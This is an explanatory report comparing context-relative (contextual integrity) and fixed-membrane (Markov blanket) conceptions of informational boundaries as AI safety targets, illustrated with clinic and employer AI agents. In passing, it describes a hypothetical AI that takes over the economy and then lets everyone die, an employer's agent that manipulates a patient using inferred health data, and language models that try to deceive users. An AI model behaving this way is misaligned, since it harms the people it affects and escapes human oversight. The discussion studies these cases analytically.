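# Context-relative and fixed-membrane conceptions of informational boundaries for AI safety

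## What an informational boundary is and why AI safety wants one

An informational boundary separates a person, or some other living system, from everything else. It limits what information about the person gets out and what influence gets in. Around 2022, several AI safety researchers took up the idea, hoping that an AI system could respect such boundaries without first having to understand everything people value. Privacy scholars were already studying the subject, and the two groups mean rather different things by a boundary.

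This report uses one example throughout. Ana tells her doctor that she is depressed. The doctor writes it down, and the clinic's AI agent, a program that answers messages and manages appointments without supervision, now holds the record. A month later, Ana's employer is planning shifts, and its own AI agent asks the clinic's agent when she will be available. What may the clinic's agent tell the employer's agent?

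On the context-relative conception, whether a flow of information breaches a boundary depends on the norms of the social context it occurs in. Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in her theory of contextual integrity. On the fixed-membrane conception, the boundary lies in the causal structure that separates Ana's interior from the rest of the world, whatever the social norms are. Andrew Critch gave this view a mathematical definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Critch's warning that he does not "just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm".

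Under the context-relative conception, whether a flow of information respects the boundary depends on roles and expectations. Ana spoke as a patient, to a doctor, about her health, for the sake of treatment. Passing the doctor's notes to the clinic's agent fits that purpose. Passing information on to her employer does not, and even a list of the hours she spends at the clinic might be too much. Under the fixed-membrane conception, it depends on the channel. Ana's mood was inside her and came out through her speech, an action she controlled, so the boundary around her held. The exchange between the two agents then takes place entirely outside her, so it does not cross a membrane drawn around Ana alone. A wristband from a workplace wellness scheme that reads her pulse while she sleeps would breach that membrane, because the readings leave her body without passing through anything she does.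 The norms of her workplace may well allow the wristband.

### Flows, crossings and violations

An information flow is the movement of information from one party or part of the world to another, by message, observation or inference. The clinic's agent might write "depression" in its reply. The employer's agent might see on a shared calendar that every Thursday at four is blocked out. Or it might combine those Thursdays with the clinic's address and a drop in Ana's output, and infer the diagnosis although nobody disclosed it.

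A crossing is any flow or influence across a boundary, and a violation is a crossing that wrongs someone. Critch illustrates the difference with two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA. If Alex does so in a way that leaves Bailey's own decision process running, and that process leads Bailey to open up as well, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Ana's conversation with her doctor works the same way. The example is less helpful for judging how intact the decision process has to be, since a tired patient who answers a leading question at the end of a long appointment has also, in some sense, decided to answer.

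### Counting information in bits

The fixed-membrane conception requires a way to measure information, which a coin flip can illustrate. Ben flips a fair coin and hides it under a cup. Carla doesn't know which of the two equally likely outcomes occurred, so she has one bit of uncertainty. If Ben writes the outcome on a slip of paper and Carla reads it, her uncertainty drops to zero, so the coin and the slip share one bit of *mutual information*. If he writes the result of some other coin flip instead, her uncertainty stays at one bit and the mutual information is zero. If he writes the wrong face 11% of the time, the slip removes half of her uncertainty, and the mutual information is 0.5 bits.

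In symbols, a yes-or-no matter whose probability of "yes" is *p* has uncertainty

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

and the mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about X minus what remains of it for someone who knows Y: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. Suppose Carla never sees the coin and simply repeats what is written on the sloppy slip. Her guess matches the coin 89 times in 100, but someone who has already read the slip learns nothing more about her guess by looking under the cup. Statisticians say that the slip screens off the coin from the guess, written I(coin; guess | slip) = 0. If Carla instead peeks under the cup and guesses what she sees, the value rises to 0.5 bits, because the peek gives her the half bit about the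 coin that the slip left out. A value above zero means that the slip is not the only link between the coin and the guess.

In Ana's case, her condition corresponds to the coin, the clinic's reply to the slip, and the employer's belief to the guess. If the reply is the employer's only source of information about her condition, the conditional mutual information between her condition and the employer's belief, given the reply, is zero. If it is above zero, the belief is linked to her condition in some other way, perhaps through the calendar. Critch uses the same quantity to measure leaks through a boundary.

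Bits measure the amount of information, not how much it matters. If one in ten of Ana's colleagues is depressed, truthfully answering whether she is depressed reveals 0.47 bits on average, less than a coin flip. A list of which of her forty working hours are free can reveal as many as forty bits, yet almost anyone would rather disclose the list. So the mathematics can establish that information leaked and by which route, but deciding which flows are serious requires a separate judgement.

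### Keeping information in and control out

The discussion so far has mostly concerned information flowing outward. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agents, considers both directions in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), a partial response to Critch. He starts from an ordinary physical barrier, which keeps objects in or out and so keeps the inside independent of the outside. He argues that without the objects, only the independence is left. Keeping information in then means maintaining the inside's privacy, and stopping outside features from controlling the inside means maintaining its free will.

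Lakin makes a similar distinction, comparing the ability to observe something to permission to read a file, and the ability to control it to permission to write to the file. Ana loses privacy if her employer's agent learns the diagnosis. If the agent then times the offer of a worse contract for the weeks when she is least able to refuse, she also loses some control over her decision.

The first loss contributes to the second, and Lakin takes this point further in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue. He remarks that other agents are sovereign from an observer's standpoint only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. He thinks the boundary no longer holds once the observer has a detailed brain scan and can simulate it. This gives AI safety a reason to care about privacy, because a system that can predict a person well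 enough is also well placed to steer her.

Complete independence would be a poor goal, though, because no doctor could treat Ana if nobody could read or influence her. Garrabrant's two directions identify what a boundary protects, but not how much of that protection a person should want.

### Why AI safety researchers want a boundary

David Dalrymple (davidad), who later directed a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), made the best-known case for boundaries as a safety target. In a January 2023 comment, reproduced in Lakin's compilation, he said his favourite target for AI alignment was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". He thought this was far less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values", and less unnatural than corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction from its makers.

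The reasoning behind this is that safety asks for less than full alignment does. As the argument runs in *Safety first* (2024), safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes do not occur, and that ought to be easier to secure than an AI that wants everything people want. Dalrymple had given the thought a more exact form in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), under the name "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". Suppose an AI plans against an explicit model of the world. The hypothesis holds that there is a set of features of possible futures, each of which humans can understand and each of which scores zero at best and below zero otherwise, such that scores near zero on all of them make human survival very likely. It adds that scores of zero are feasible. Progress by Critch and Garrabrant on formalising boundaries was his main ground for optimism. He expected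 to find some property Q with

all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone,

where CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Q demands less than the whole of ethics and more than bare survival, and respect for boundaries was his candidate.

Lakin's *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023), which Dalrymple endorsed, outlines an AI that would act on such a property. This "night watchman" would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing else. Its utility is the lowest score of any citizen, where a citizen's score falls the more badly anyone has violated their boundaries and the further they are below a baseline of natural resources. An advantage is that no benefit to a million people makes up for a violation against the worst-off citizen. A drawback is that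 once one citizen has suffered a grave violation, utility does not fall further if others suffer violations up to the same degree.

The target is modest and leaves out some harms, which its advocates mostly accept. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, in an explanation of Dalrymple's plan that Lakin quotes, concede that such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably could not keep them from dying of cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. Dalrymple agreed with Lakin that clean air and clean water would need to be specified separately.

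A commenter on Lakin's compilation raised a harder case. An AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everybody dies, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. If that is right, respect for boundaries does not imply "don't kill everyone", and Q must contain something more. Lakin replied that an AI which had promised to support people and then broke its promise would be stealing from them. This reply works only if a promise can become part of a person's boundary, and promises are social. The resource baseline in the night watchman's utility looks like the better defence, but it does not follow from the boundary idea.

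Critch's motive is different. He hopes that very different parties will find it easier to agree on respect for boundaries than on any particular list of preferences, because respect for boundaries can be stated in widely shared terms such as causation and mutual information. He calls this speculation, but suspects that some version of it can be proved as a theorem.

Dalrymple's focus has since shifted away from boundaries. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme now has Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical advisor. Since May 2026 it has concentrated on formally verified software and cybersecurity, and its stated aims do not include personal boundaries. In a *Dialogue* (2026) with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple argues that the best language models now understand what it means to be good, which makes alignment much easier than he had thought. In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026),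 an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he puts the risk of doom below five percent.

If he is right, the need for a stopgap morality is less pressing. But Alfour denies that language models have discovered any such thing, and Dalrymple grants that they still often try to deceive their users. While they do, a standard that outsiders can check without relying on the model's moral sense keeps much of its appeal.

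### Three questions

The debate about boundaries often runs three questions together:

1. Where does the boundary lie?
2. When is a crossing wrong?
3. What enforces the boundary?

In a dialogue with Dalrymple, Lakin suggests that much of AI safety would follow if one could locate the important boundaries in the world and then somehow protect them, and Dalrymple agrees. Dalrymple later raises the case of a patient who consents to surgery. He says an overzealous protector would stop the scalpel from puncturing her skin. The protector would have located the boundary correctly and enforced it perfectly, but kept the surgeon from removing her tumour. Dalrymple looks to Critch's notion of "boundary protocols" to supply what is missing, but admits that he does not see how to fill in the mathematics.

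Dalrymple clarified that a boundary divides up a causal model of the world and need not follow any surface in physical space. An action pierces the boundary if it makes that model predict worse than a rival model with the same parts but no limits on how they influence each other. Wrongdoing isn't part of this definition, so a surgeon pierces a patient's boundary just as a mugger would. The definition may also miss some boundaries people care about. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that culture and local law set property and municipal boundaries in practice, and that these vary wildly.

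Norms are the most direct way to judge when a crossing is wrong. The same reader asked what substances, and how much of them, one person may put into another before it counts as a violation, giving as examples the carbon dioxide in a breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol. All of these enter the body, and people use custom, consent and harm to tell them apart. Similarly, Ana can properly tell her doctor her diagnosis, but it would be improper for the clinic's agent to repeat the same sentence to her employer.

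Neither conception settles how a boundary should be enforced. The clinic could rely on its agent to judge each request, or it could install a software barrier that blocks a class of information flows whatever the agent judges. For instance, it could deny the agent access to diagnoses while it handles messages from outside. Computer security has long used such barriers. Lakin points to Mark Miller's object-capability model, in which a process can read or write only what it holds permission for. A barrier like this would keep Ana's diagnosis from her employer however cleverly the employer's agent asked. But it would also stop the clinic's agent from sharing the diagnosis when Ana needs lighter shifts and has asked the clinic to explain why to her employer.

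## Contextual integrity: boundaries made of social norms

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, devised contextual integrity to explain what people feel they are losing when a new technology prompts privacy complaints. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of separate spheres, each with its own rules for who should get what. She developed the theory at length in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) restates the definition: a practice preserves privacy when the information flows it generates conform to the legitimate norms of their context, and violates privacy when they breach those norms.

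Under this definition, withholding information is not inherently better than sharing it. In cryptographers' standard example, Eve listens to Alice and Bob talking, and anything she learns is a loss. Nissenbaum denies that Eve always violates someone's privacy, so privacy and usefulness conflict less often than people suppose. For example, a landlord who asks a prospective tenant about her finances does not violate her privacy, in Nissenbaum's view, because that flow of information is appropriate.

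### What a norm has to specify

A complete norm has five parameters: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. When Ana describes her symptoms at the clinic, she is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information is about symptoms, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. Changing one parameter can change whether the flow is appropriate.

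| What changes | The new flow | Verdict under familiar norms |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Ana's manager asks her for the same account of her symptoms | Improper |
| Sender | Ana's manager rings the doctor to describe her low moods | Improper, unless Ana agreed or is in danger |
| Subject | Ana describes a colleague's symptoms | Improper, though her mother's would be relevant family history |
| Type of information | The doctor asks Ana how she voted | Improper |
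| Transmission principle | The doctor listens on the understanding that the clinic may sell what Ana says | Improper |

People act as senders, recipients or subjects of information in particular capacities. If Ana's doctor is also her brother-in-law and she confides in him over dinner, he is listening as a relative rather than as her doctor, so different norms apply.

If a description of an information flow leaves out a parameter, readers often can't tell whether the flow is appropriate. "The clinic shared Ana's data" could mean that the clinic referred her to a specialist or sold her data to an advertiser. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum ran two large surveys using short scenarios. Nissenbaum reports that people were sensitive to all five parameters and that incomplete descriptions could be read in different ways.

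Earlier writers, including James Rachels, had often equated privacy with a person's control over information about herself. In other respects Rachels anticipated Nissenbaum. He argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that people maintain different relationships partly by letting different people know different things, and that each kind of relationship carries an idea of how much the parties should know about each other. Nissenbaum's essay *Privacy in Context*, which shares its title with her book, names him among the philosophers who had already recognised context-relative norms. For her, however, the subject's control is only one transmission principle among many, so even Ana's say over her own record depends on the norm. A witness under oath, for example, has to answer. Nissenbaum also cites a rule from the US health-privacy law HIPAA, under which a clinic may show a patient his own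 psychotherapy notes only if his psychiatrist approves.

Norms with this structure are precise enough for a computer to check. In 2006 Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum translated part of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A rule can then make one flow depend on an earlier one, as confidentiality does, and an auditor can search a log for messages that break the rules. They showed that the logic could express three US privacy laws. Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum point out in a 2017 survey of how computer scientists use the theory that this work formalised only the norms and left out the purposes that justify them. Benthall reprints the survey in *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018).

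### Why no place or type of data fixes the boundary

In the 2004 article Nissenbaum claimed that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". If so, one cannot draw the boundary around a place or a type of data, or along a line between public and private, and treat everything outside it as fair game. She does not number her premises, but her examples supply them:

1. A line that separates proper flows from improper ones must give the same verdict on any two flows that fall on the same side of it.
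2. Two flows in the same place can deserve different verdicts. A fellow protester may notice Ana at a rally, but a police camera that records her there is another matter.
3. Two flows of the same type of information can deserve different verdicts. A doctor may ask Ana's age and a bank teller may not, in an example that Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives when explaining the theory.
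4. Two flows of "public" information can deserve different verdicts. Anyone could read a paper court record by going to the courthouse, but an online copy reaches different people under different conditions.
5. So neither the place, nor the type of information, nor the line between public and private separates proper flows from improper ones.

Electronic toll tags changed how information about drivers flows, though the road is as public as before. A toll collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were and would remember a few cars at most. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a central database, which keeps a complete and permanent record and links it to a credit card. Defenders of the tags argued that drivers are in public anyway, but this overlooks the changes in the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle.

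A context such as health care consists of roles, activities, purposes and norms rather than a place, so it can occur anywhere. If Ana's doctor rings her at home about her medication, the norms of health care govern the call. They do not govern a conversation about football between the doctor and the receptionist, even in the consulting room.

The examples are hard to dispute, but it is less clear how far they count against the fixed-membrane conception. Critch's boundary divides a causal model, not physical space. Someone who locates Ana's boundary in such a model can accept every step of the argument, as long as they do not also claim that every crossing is wrong. The argument does refute the view that a boundary determines both where the line is and when crossing it wrongs someone.

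### From a warning to a verdict

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's online glossary, *Privacy in Context*, breaks the theory's evaluation procedure into steps. Suppose the clinic's agent applies them to the request from the employer's agent. It first identifies the context, which is health care on the clinic's side even though the request comes from a workplace. It then describes the proposed flow using the five parameters, looks for norms that govern such flows, and compares the flow with any it finds. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If the flow departs from a norm, it is presumed to violate privacy. If no norm covers the flow, the glossary calls the gap a *lacuna*, which needs further evaluation just as a breach does.

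Sending the diagnosis would be a breach, but sending a list of the hours when Ana is free looks more like a case the norms don't cover. Although employees routinely tell their managers when they can work, there is no settled norm for a clinic's software sending that information to an employer's software.

The further evaluation has three layers. The agent first considers who gains and who loses. The employer gets a better rota and Ana may be spared a clash with an appointment, but somebody might work out why she is at the clinic so often. The agent then considers moral and political values such as autonomy and fairness, where it matters that nobody has asked Ana. Finally, it considers the purposes of the context, which Nissenbaum thinks most privacy debates neglect. Patients who fear that the wrong people will learn about their health may lie to their doctors or stay away. This damage to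 health care itself would count against the disclosure even if the employer gained more than Ana lost.

Changing one parameter may be enough to make the flow appropriate, so the agent need not refuse outright. It could ask Ana first, which would make her consent the transmission principle. The purposes of health care can also count against the patient's wishes. If Ana had a dangerous infection, they might favour telling public health officials even if she objected.

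### Whether the theory only ratifies custom

Contextual integrity treats departures from existing norms as suspect, so it seems bound to defend whatever people already do. Nissenbaum partly accepts this objection. She replies that a departure is a warning that prompts an evaluation, after which the change may prove welcome. She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes that they reflect a compromise between many interests. Her later examples also include norms that people came to think too lax. Americans shared their Social Security numbers freely for decades, until identity fraud gave them a reason to restrict the practice.

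The reply works for new practices but less well for old ones. Imagine a town where employers have always phoned the company doctor to ask for diagnoses. The calls conform to local norms, so under the glossary's procedure the analysis stops before anyone asks whether the norm is good. Nissenbaum's definition requires *legitimate* norms, so the calls may violate privacy even though the procedure would never detect it. By her 2019 article, she had come to think that an analyst can map a practice and apply the three layers directly, without first finding an older practice to compare it with. An analyst can therefore use the theory to condemn a custom, but only if they think to examine a flow that has raised no alarm.

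Nissenbaum expects critical theorists to call her idea of a settled compromise a fiction, since practices often become entrenched because they suit the powerful. She hopes careful evaluation will expose such cases. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Contexts are Political*, think the theory needs a fuller account of how contexts form and change, and describe economic capital as competing over social norms.

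The evaluation leaves a lot of room for judgement. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Mihailis Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted the theory, even neutral judges would tend to side with corporations, which can afford to argue better about contexts and purposes. He cites other critics, including the sociologist James Rule, who doubt that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts. Diamantis writes about courts, but his worry also applies to AI agents. The employer's agent could plausibly argue that knowing about Ana's depression would let it plan gentler shifts and so help her recover. This argument appeals to the purpose of health care, but the employer has other reasons for wanting the diagnosis.

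### Two meanings of "context"

Computer scientists who take up the theory often use "context" in a different sense from Nissenbaum's. For her, a context is a social sphere, such as health care or education. In context-aware computing, which builds devices that respond to their surroundings, Anind Dey and colleagues defined context as any information that characterises the situation of the people, places or objects relevant to a user's interaction with an application. Typical examples are location, identity and state. Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum found both senses in the papers they surveyed, sometimes blended together. They also describe Paul Dourish's objection to treating context as a fixed container for activity. In his view, people create and change context as they interact, as when two colleagues move from business to personal matters and back.

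The clinic's agent may have detailed information about its situation, including that the message arrived on a Tuesday morning from a verified address and that Ana's next appointment is on Thursday at four. None of this establishes whether the norms of health care or those of employment apply, or what either set of norms permits. Such information is more useful for enforcing a norm that somebody has already settled. In an example from Dey and colleagues, a system that records what people say in a meeting room could note who was present and, by default, restrict the recording to them.

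The survey also found that the theory is hard to apply to platforms that serve several spheres at once. An assistant that handled Ana's medical, work and family messages would be such a platform. It could use contextual integrity to identify the expectations in each sphere, but the theory would be much less helpful when those expectations conflict.

### Inferences and raw signals

Nissenbaum's 2019 article is about inferences, such as the employer's deduction of Ana's diagnosis from her calendar. She compares them to a food chain, in which higher-order data is derived from lower-order data. Her best-known case is the retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum rejects companies' common assumption that if they may hold purchase data, they may also hold whatever they can deduce from it. A norm about calendar entries does not automatically cover a diagnosis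 inferred from them, so the employer needs a separate justification for holding the diagnosis. The sensitivity of the diagnosis might even justify tighter rules for the calendar.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply lower down the chain, to the raw signals from sensors and devices that Nissenbaum calls *data primitives*. These include mouse clicks, satellite coordinates and readings from motion detectors. Norms apply to information that people understand, such as an address or an illness, but data primitives mean nothing to the people they concern until someone interprets them. Nissenbaum recalls a manufacturer of smart lighting and heating who insisted that privacy could not be designed into its system because it handled only readings of temperature, light and motion. Yet such readings can reveal where people are in a building. She admits that contextual integrity, taken literally, does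 not seem to determine whether a flow of data primitives respects or violates privacy.

The workplace wristband that reads Ana's pulse while she sleeps produces this sort of data. The fixed-membrane conception can still be applied to it, because the mutual information between the readings and Ana's interior does not depend on how anyone interprets the readings. Nissenbaum anticipates a similar argument from those who define privacy as secrecy, and replies that it only postpones the problem. Nobody defends secrecy for all data in all circumstances, so its defenders must eventually explain why some flows deserve protection and others do not, which requires knowing what the data means. Her reply applies equally to mutual information. Still, contextual integrity cannot be applied until the data has been interpreted, so a method that detects leaks before then would be useful to it. This is one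 attraction of the later causal versions of contextual integrity.

### Influence, and a broader idea of appropriateness

Nissenbaum offers contextual integrity as an account of the transfer of personal information, not as a full definition of privacy. It covers more than secrecy, because norms can require a flow of information as well as forbid one, such as when US citizens have to report their earnings to the tax authority. Norms also govern what recipients do with information. For example, a doctor must not repeat something heard in confidence.

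The theory does not cover influence on a person's mind. The employer's agent commits a breach by obtaining the diagnosis, but if it then uses the diagnosis to time its offer of a worse contract, none of the five parameters describes how the offer affects Ana's decision. Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. A norm could then allow the employer to use Ana's free hours for planning shifts but not for timing an offer. Even with that parameter, an agent that knew nothing about Ana and wore her down by repeating the offer forty times would breach no norm of information flow.

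*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) applies the concept of appropriateness to conduct, dress and speech as well as to information. Among strangers, appropriateness rests on norms, and a behaviour is normative when a community's conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws. They follow others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, without being able to state them precisely. If Ana's colleagues generally frown on managers who press people who are feeling low, there is a norm against the forty offers.

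A drawback of the wider scope is that the same definition yields the opposite norm in an office that admires hard bargaining. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour, but their definition of a norm includes nothing like the purposes Nissenbaum uses to judge norms.

Leibo and colleagues also think appropriateness is a better guide to governing AI than alignment. In their view, societies do not need shared goals because they have ways of resolving conflicts between people who want different things. Critch hopes for something similar from respect for boundaries. But he looks for common ground in causation, while Leibo and colleagues look to conventions that they describe as context-dependent and often arbitrary.

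An AI system has to learn such conventions before it can rely on them. Leibo and colleagues are optimistic that language models can do this, because the models are trained on vast amounts of human writing. AI safety researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Language models can already predict which of the two somebody is likely to want back. If they can also predict norms about information, the clinic's agent could apply contextual integrity without a written list of every norm. Researchers have built benchmarks based on the theory to test whether they can.

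## Markov blankets and membranes: boundaries made of causal separation

Contextual integrity works only where somebody knows the norms. The fixed-membrane conception starts from a model of what influences what and looks for the variables that separate Ana from everything else. Its main tool, the Markov blanket, comes from statistics and was not originally about people or privacy.

### Blankets in a network of variables

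The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for networks of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, and means that the child depends directly on the parent. Here is a small network about Ana's working day:

bad news → mood → lateness → warning letter

train strike → train delay → lateness

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues define the Markov blanket of a variable as the smallest set of other variables that makes it conditionally independent of the rest of the network. The blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. For Ana's mood, these are the bad news, her lateness and the train delay. Someone who knows all three learns nothing more about her mood from the warning letter or the strike.

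The train delay belongs in the blanket even though it has no effect on Ana's mood. Ignoring the bad news, suppose that low moods and train delays each occur on half of all days, independently, and that Ana is late whenever at least one of them occurs. When she is late, the chance that her mood is low is two in three. If her manager then learns that the trains ran on time, he can be certain that her mood is low. If he learns that they were delayed, the chance drops to one in two. So once he knows that she was late, train punctuality data that isn't about Ana can reveal her state of mind.

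### From variables to organisms

From about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators used Markov blankets to describe the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. The blanket consists of *sensory* and *active* states, which separate internal states from external ones. *Knowing one's place* (2015) suggests that a cell's surface may serve as its blanket. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) identifies a nervous system's blanket as the sense organs and the organs that produce movement. Friston also tried to show that blankets form spontaneously. In a 2013 simulation, he let particles drift through a viscous fluid under short-range forces until they gathered into a blob, then treated the influences among them as a network containing a blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this changes the concept, because Pearl's blanket is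 a feature of a scientist's model and turning it into a part of the organism takes further assumptions.

Critch divides the world in nearly the same way. After his second draft, he found a diagram almost identical to his own in a 2022 book by Friston and two colleagues. But he rejects the book's theory that organisms act to minimise surprise. He points out that many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that the theory leaves out bargains that let organisms save energy for other goals. He thinks organisms more likely exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers. This difference matters for ethics because he wants a boundary to protect a person's decisions rather than her freedom from surprise.

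### Four parts of the world

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch says a living system has four properties. It is part of the world. It has a boundary that causally separates its interior from everything else, though only approximately. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The interior and the boundary together make decisions that maintain all four properties.

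To make this precise, he represents the world as a *Markov chain*, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each state describes everything there is at that moment, without simplification. (He knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics.) He then splits each state into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the system's interior, such as Ana's organs, moods and memories.
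- A, the active boundary, contains the features that the viscera mainly control, such as what she says.
- P, the passive boundary, contains the features that the environment mainly controls, such as the pattern of light on her retinas.
- E, the environment, is everything else, including her doctor, both AI agents and her medical record.

The four parts together must account for the whole state without counting anything twice, but they need not occupy separate regions of space.

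A perfect boundary requires that four kinds of direct influence be absent from one time step to the next. Each row of the table shows what a part may directly affect at the next step.

| | Next V | Next A | Next P | Next E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V now | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| A now | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P now | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E now | **no** | **no** | yes | yes |

The environment can therefore affect Ana's interior only through her perceptions, and her interior can affect the environment only through her actions. Friston's school imposes similar restrictions. In *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018), for example, internal states cannot influence sensory states, and external states cannot influence active states.

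Critch describes a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence flows out through one channel and in through another, and approximate because no real organism seals itself off completely.

### Measuring the leaks

Since the four forbidden influences are never quite absent, Critch measures how much information takes those routes. Write a prime for the next time step, and φ for a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Then

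Infil(φ) = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfil(φ) = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

where I is conditional mutual information under φ, and Agg combines the values from all time steps, for instance by taking their average or their maximum.

Suppose an observer knows Ana's present interior, actions and perceptions, and wants to predict her next interior state and actions. Infiltration is how much knowing the environment as well would improve the prediction. Now suppose the observer knows her present actions, her perceptions and the environment, but not her interior, and wants to predict her next perceptions and the next state of the environment. Exfiltration is how much knowing her interior as well would improve that prediction.

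The formulas condition on more than the boundary so that they measure only new leaks, not information the two sides already share. Suppose Ana told her doctor something last week and both of them remember it. Her interior and the environment now share information that her boundary no longer carries, so her present actions and perceptions do not screen her interior off from the outside. By the ordinary definition, they are not a Markov blanket. Both of Critch's measures can still be zero, because Ana's memory today follows from her own memory yesterday, and the doctor's follows from his.

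### Ana's secret in bits

Suppose Ana's interior holds a secret that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", such as whether she intends to resign. She gives nothing away, and nothing outside her bears on the matter. A scanner then reads the secret directly from her brain and writes the answer into a file, correctly 90% of the time. The exfiltration in that step is the mutual information between the secret and the file:

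I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E) = 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

If she has already said it aloud, her action carries the whole bit. Someone who knows her action has no uncertainty left for the scanner to reduce, so exfiltration is zero, even though the scanner works exactly as before. A few variations show how the measure behaves:

| Situation when the scanner runs | Exfiltration in that step |
|---|---|
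| Ana has given nothing away | 0.53 bits |
| Ana has just dropped a hint that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the scanner's | 0.36 bits |
| Ana has just said it aloud | 0 |
| Ana has just said the opposite, as she invariably does | 0 |
| Ana's doctor already has the correct answer on file | 0 |

The last row has awkward consequences for privacy. Critch's environment contains everyone except Ana, so once her doctor knows the secret, the environment already contains it. If her employer then scans her and learns the secret too, exfiltration is still zero, because the formula does not include the recipient, one of Nissenbaum's five parameters.

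The result also depends on Agg, which Critch leaves open. A second reading whose errors are independent of the first's leaks a further 0.21 bits, but no number of readings can leak more than one bit in total, because that is all the secret contains. The average leak over time therefore shrinks towards zero as scanning continues, even though the employer becomes practically certain of the answer. The maximum stays at 0.53 bits. The maximum looks like the better choice for a safety standard, since a single leak can do lasting damage.

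Someone also has to choose φ. If only one in ten employees in Ana's position intends to resign, an equally accurate scanner leaks 0.21 bits instead of 0.53, because there is less uncertainty to remove. An AI system that limited itself to 0.3 bits per person could scan her under this assumption but not under the one that gives 0.53 bits.

Fully detailed states cause a further difficulty. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that in a wide class of deterministic systems, conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite. For example, a temperature has infinitely many decimal places, and a device that copies it exactly transfers all of them. In such a system, an AI could use the measure to detect a leak, but not to distinguish a slight leak from a total one. Bian and Bollt propose dividing the states into a finite number of levels. Critch allows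 the world to develop partly at random, and enough noise also keeps the values finite. Either way, the number of bits depends on how finely somebody describes Ana and her surroundings.

The length of a time step probably matters more than Critch supposes. He mentions that later work could add a parameter for it but doesn't think it crucial. Suppose each step lasts a day. One morning Ana's employer decides to cut her hours. She reads his email at noon and is miserable by evening. At the start of the day the decision was already in the environment, but her perceptions didn't yet reflect it, so the formula gives a positive infiltration even though the news reached her through her eyes in the ordinary way. The apparent infiltration disappears only if the steps are short enough to separate the light reaching her eyes from her brain's response.

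### Whether a pulse is an action

Garrabrant welcomed the post, particularly its separation of outward from inward influence, which he had been treating as symmetrical. But in the comments he doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into A and P, because some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. He proposed defining the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, defining the perceptive part in the same way for the environment, and letting the two overlap.

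Critch replied that one could assign each feature using Shapley values, which in game theory divide the credit for a joint result among the contributors. A feature would then belong to A if the viscera controlled more of it than the environment did. Garrabrant found the forced division "a little too approximate to my taste".

Ana's wristband reads her pulse while she sleeps. Her heart produces the pulse, so on Critch's proposal the pulse is a feature that her viscera control, and it belongs to the active boundary. The wristband then picks up only what her "actions" already reveal, and exfiltration is zero. If the active boundary contained only what Ana does on purpose, the pulse would lie outside it and the readings would be a leak. Critch describes the active features as "interpretable as 'actions'", which suggests that he would want to count the leak, but nothing in the formulas distinguishes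 a heartbeat from speech. For the membrane to protect people from such wristbands, the definition of the active boundary would have to include intention.

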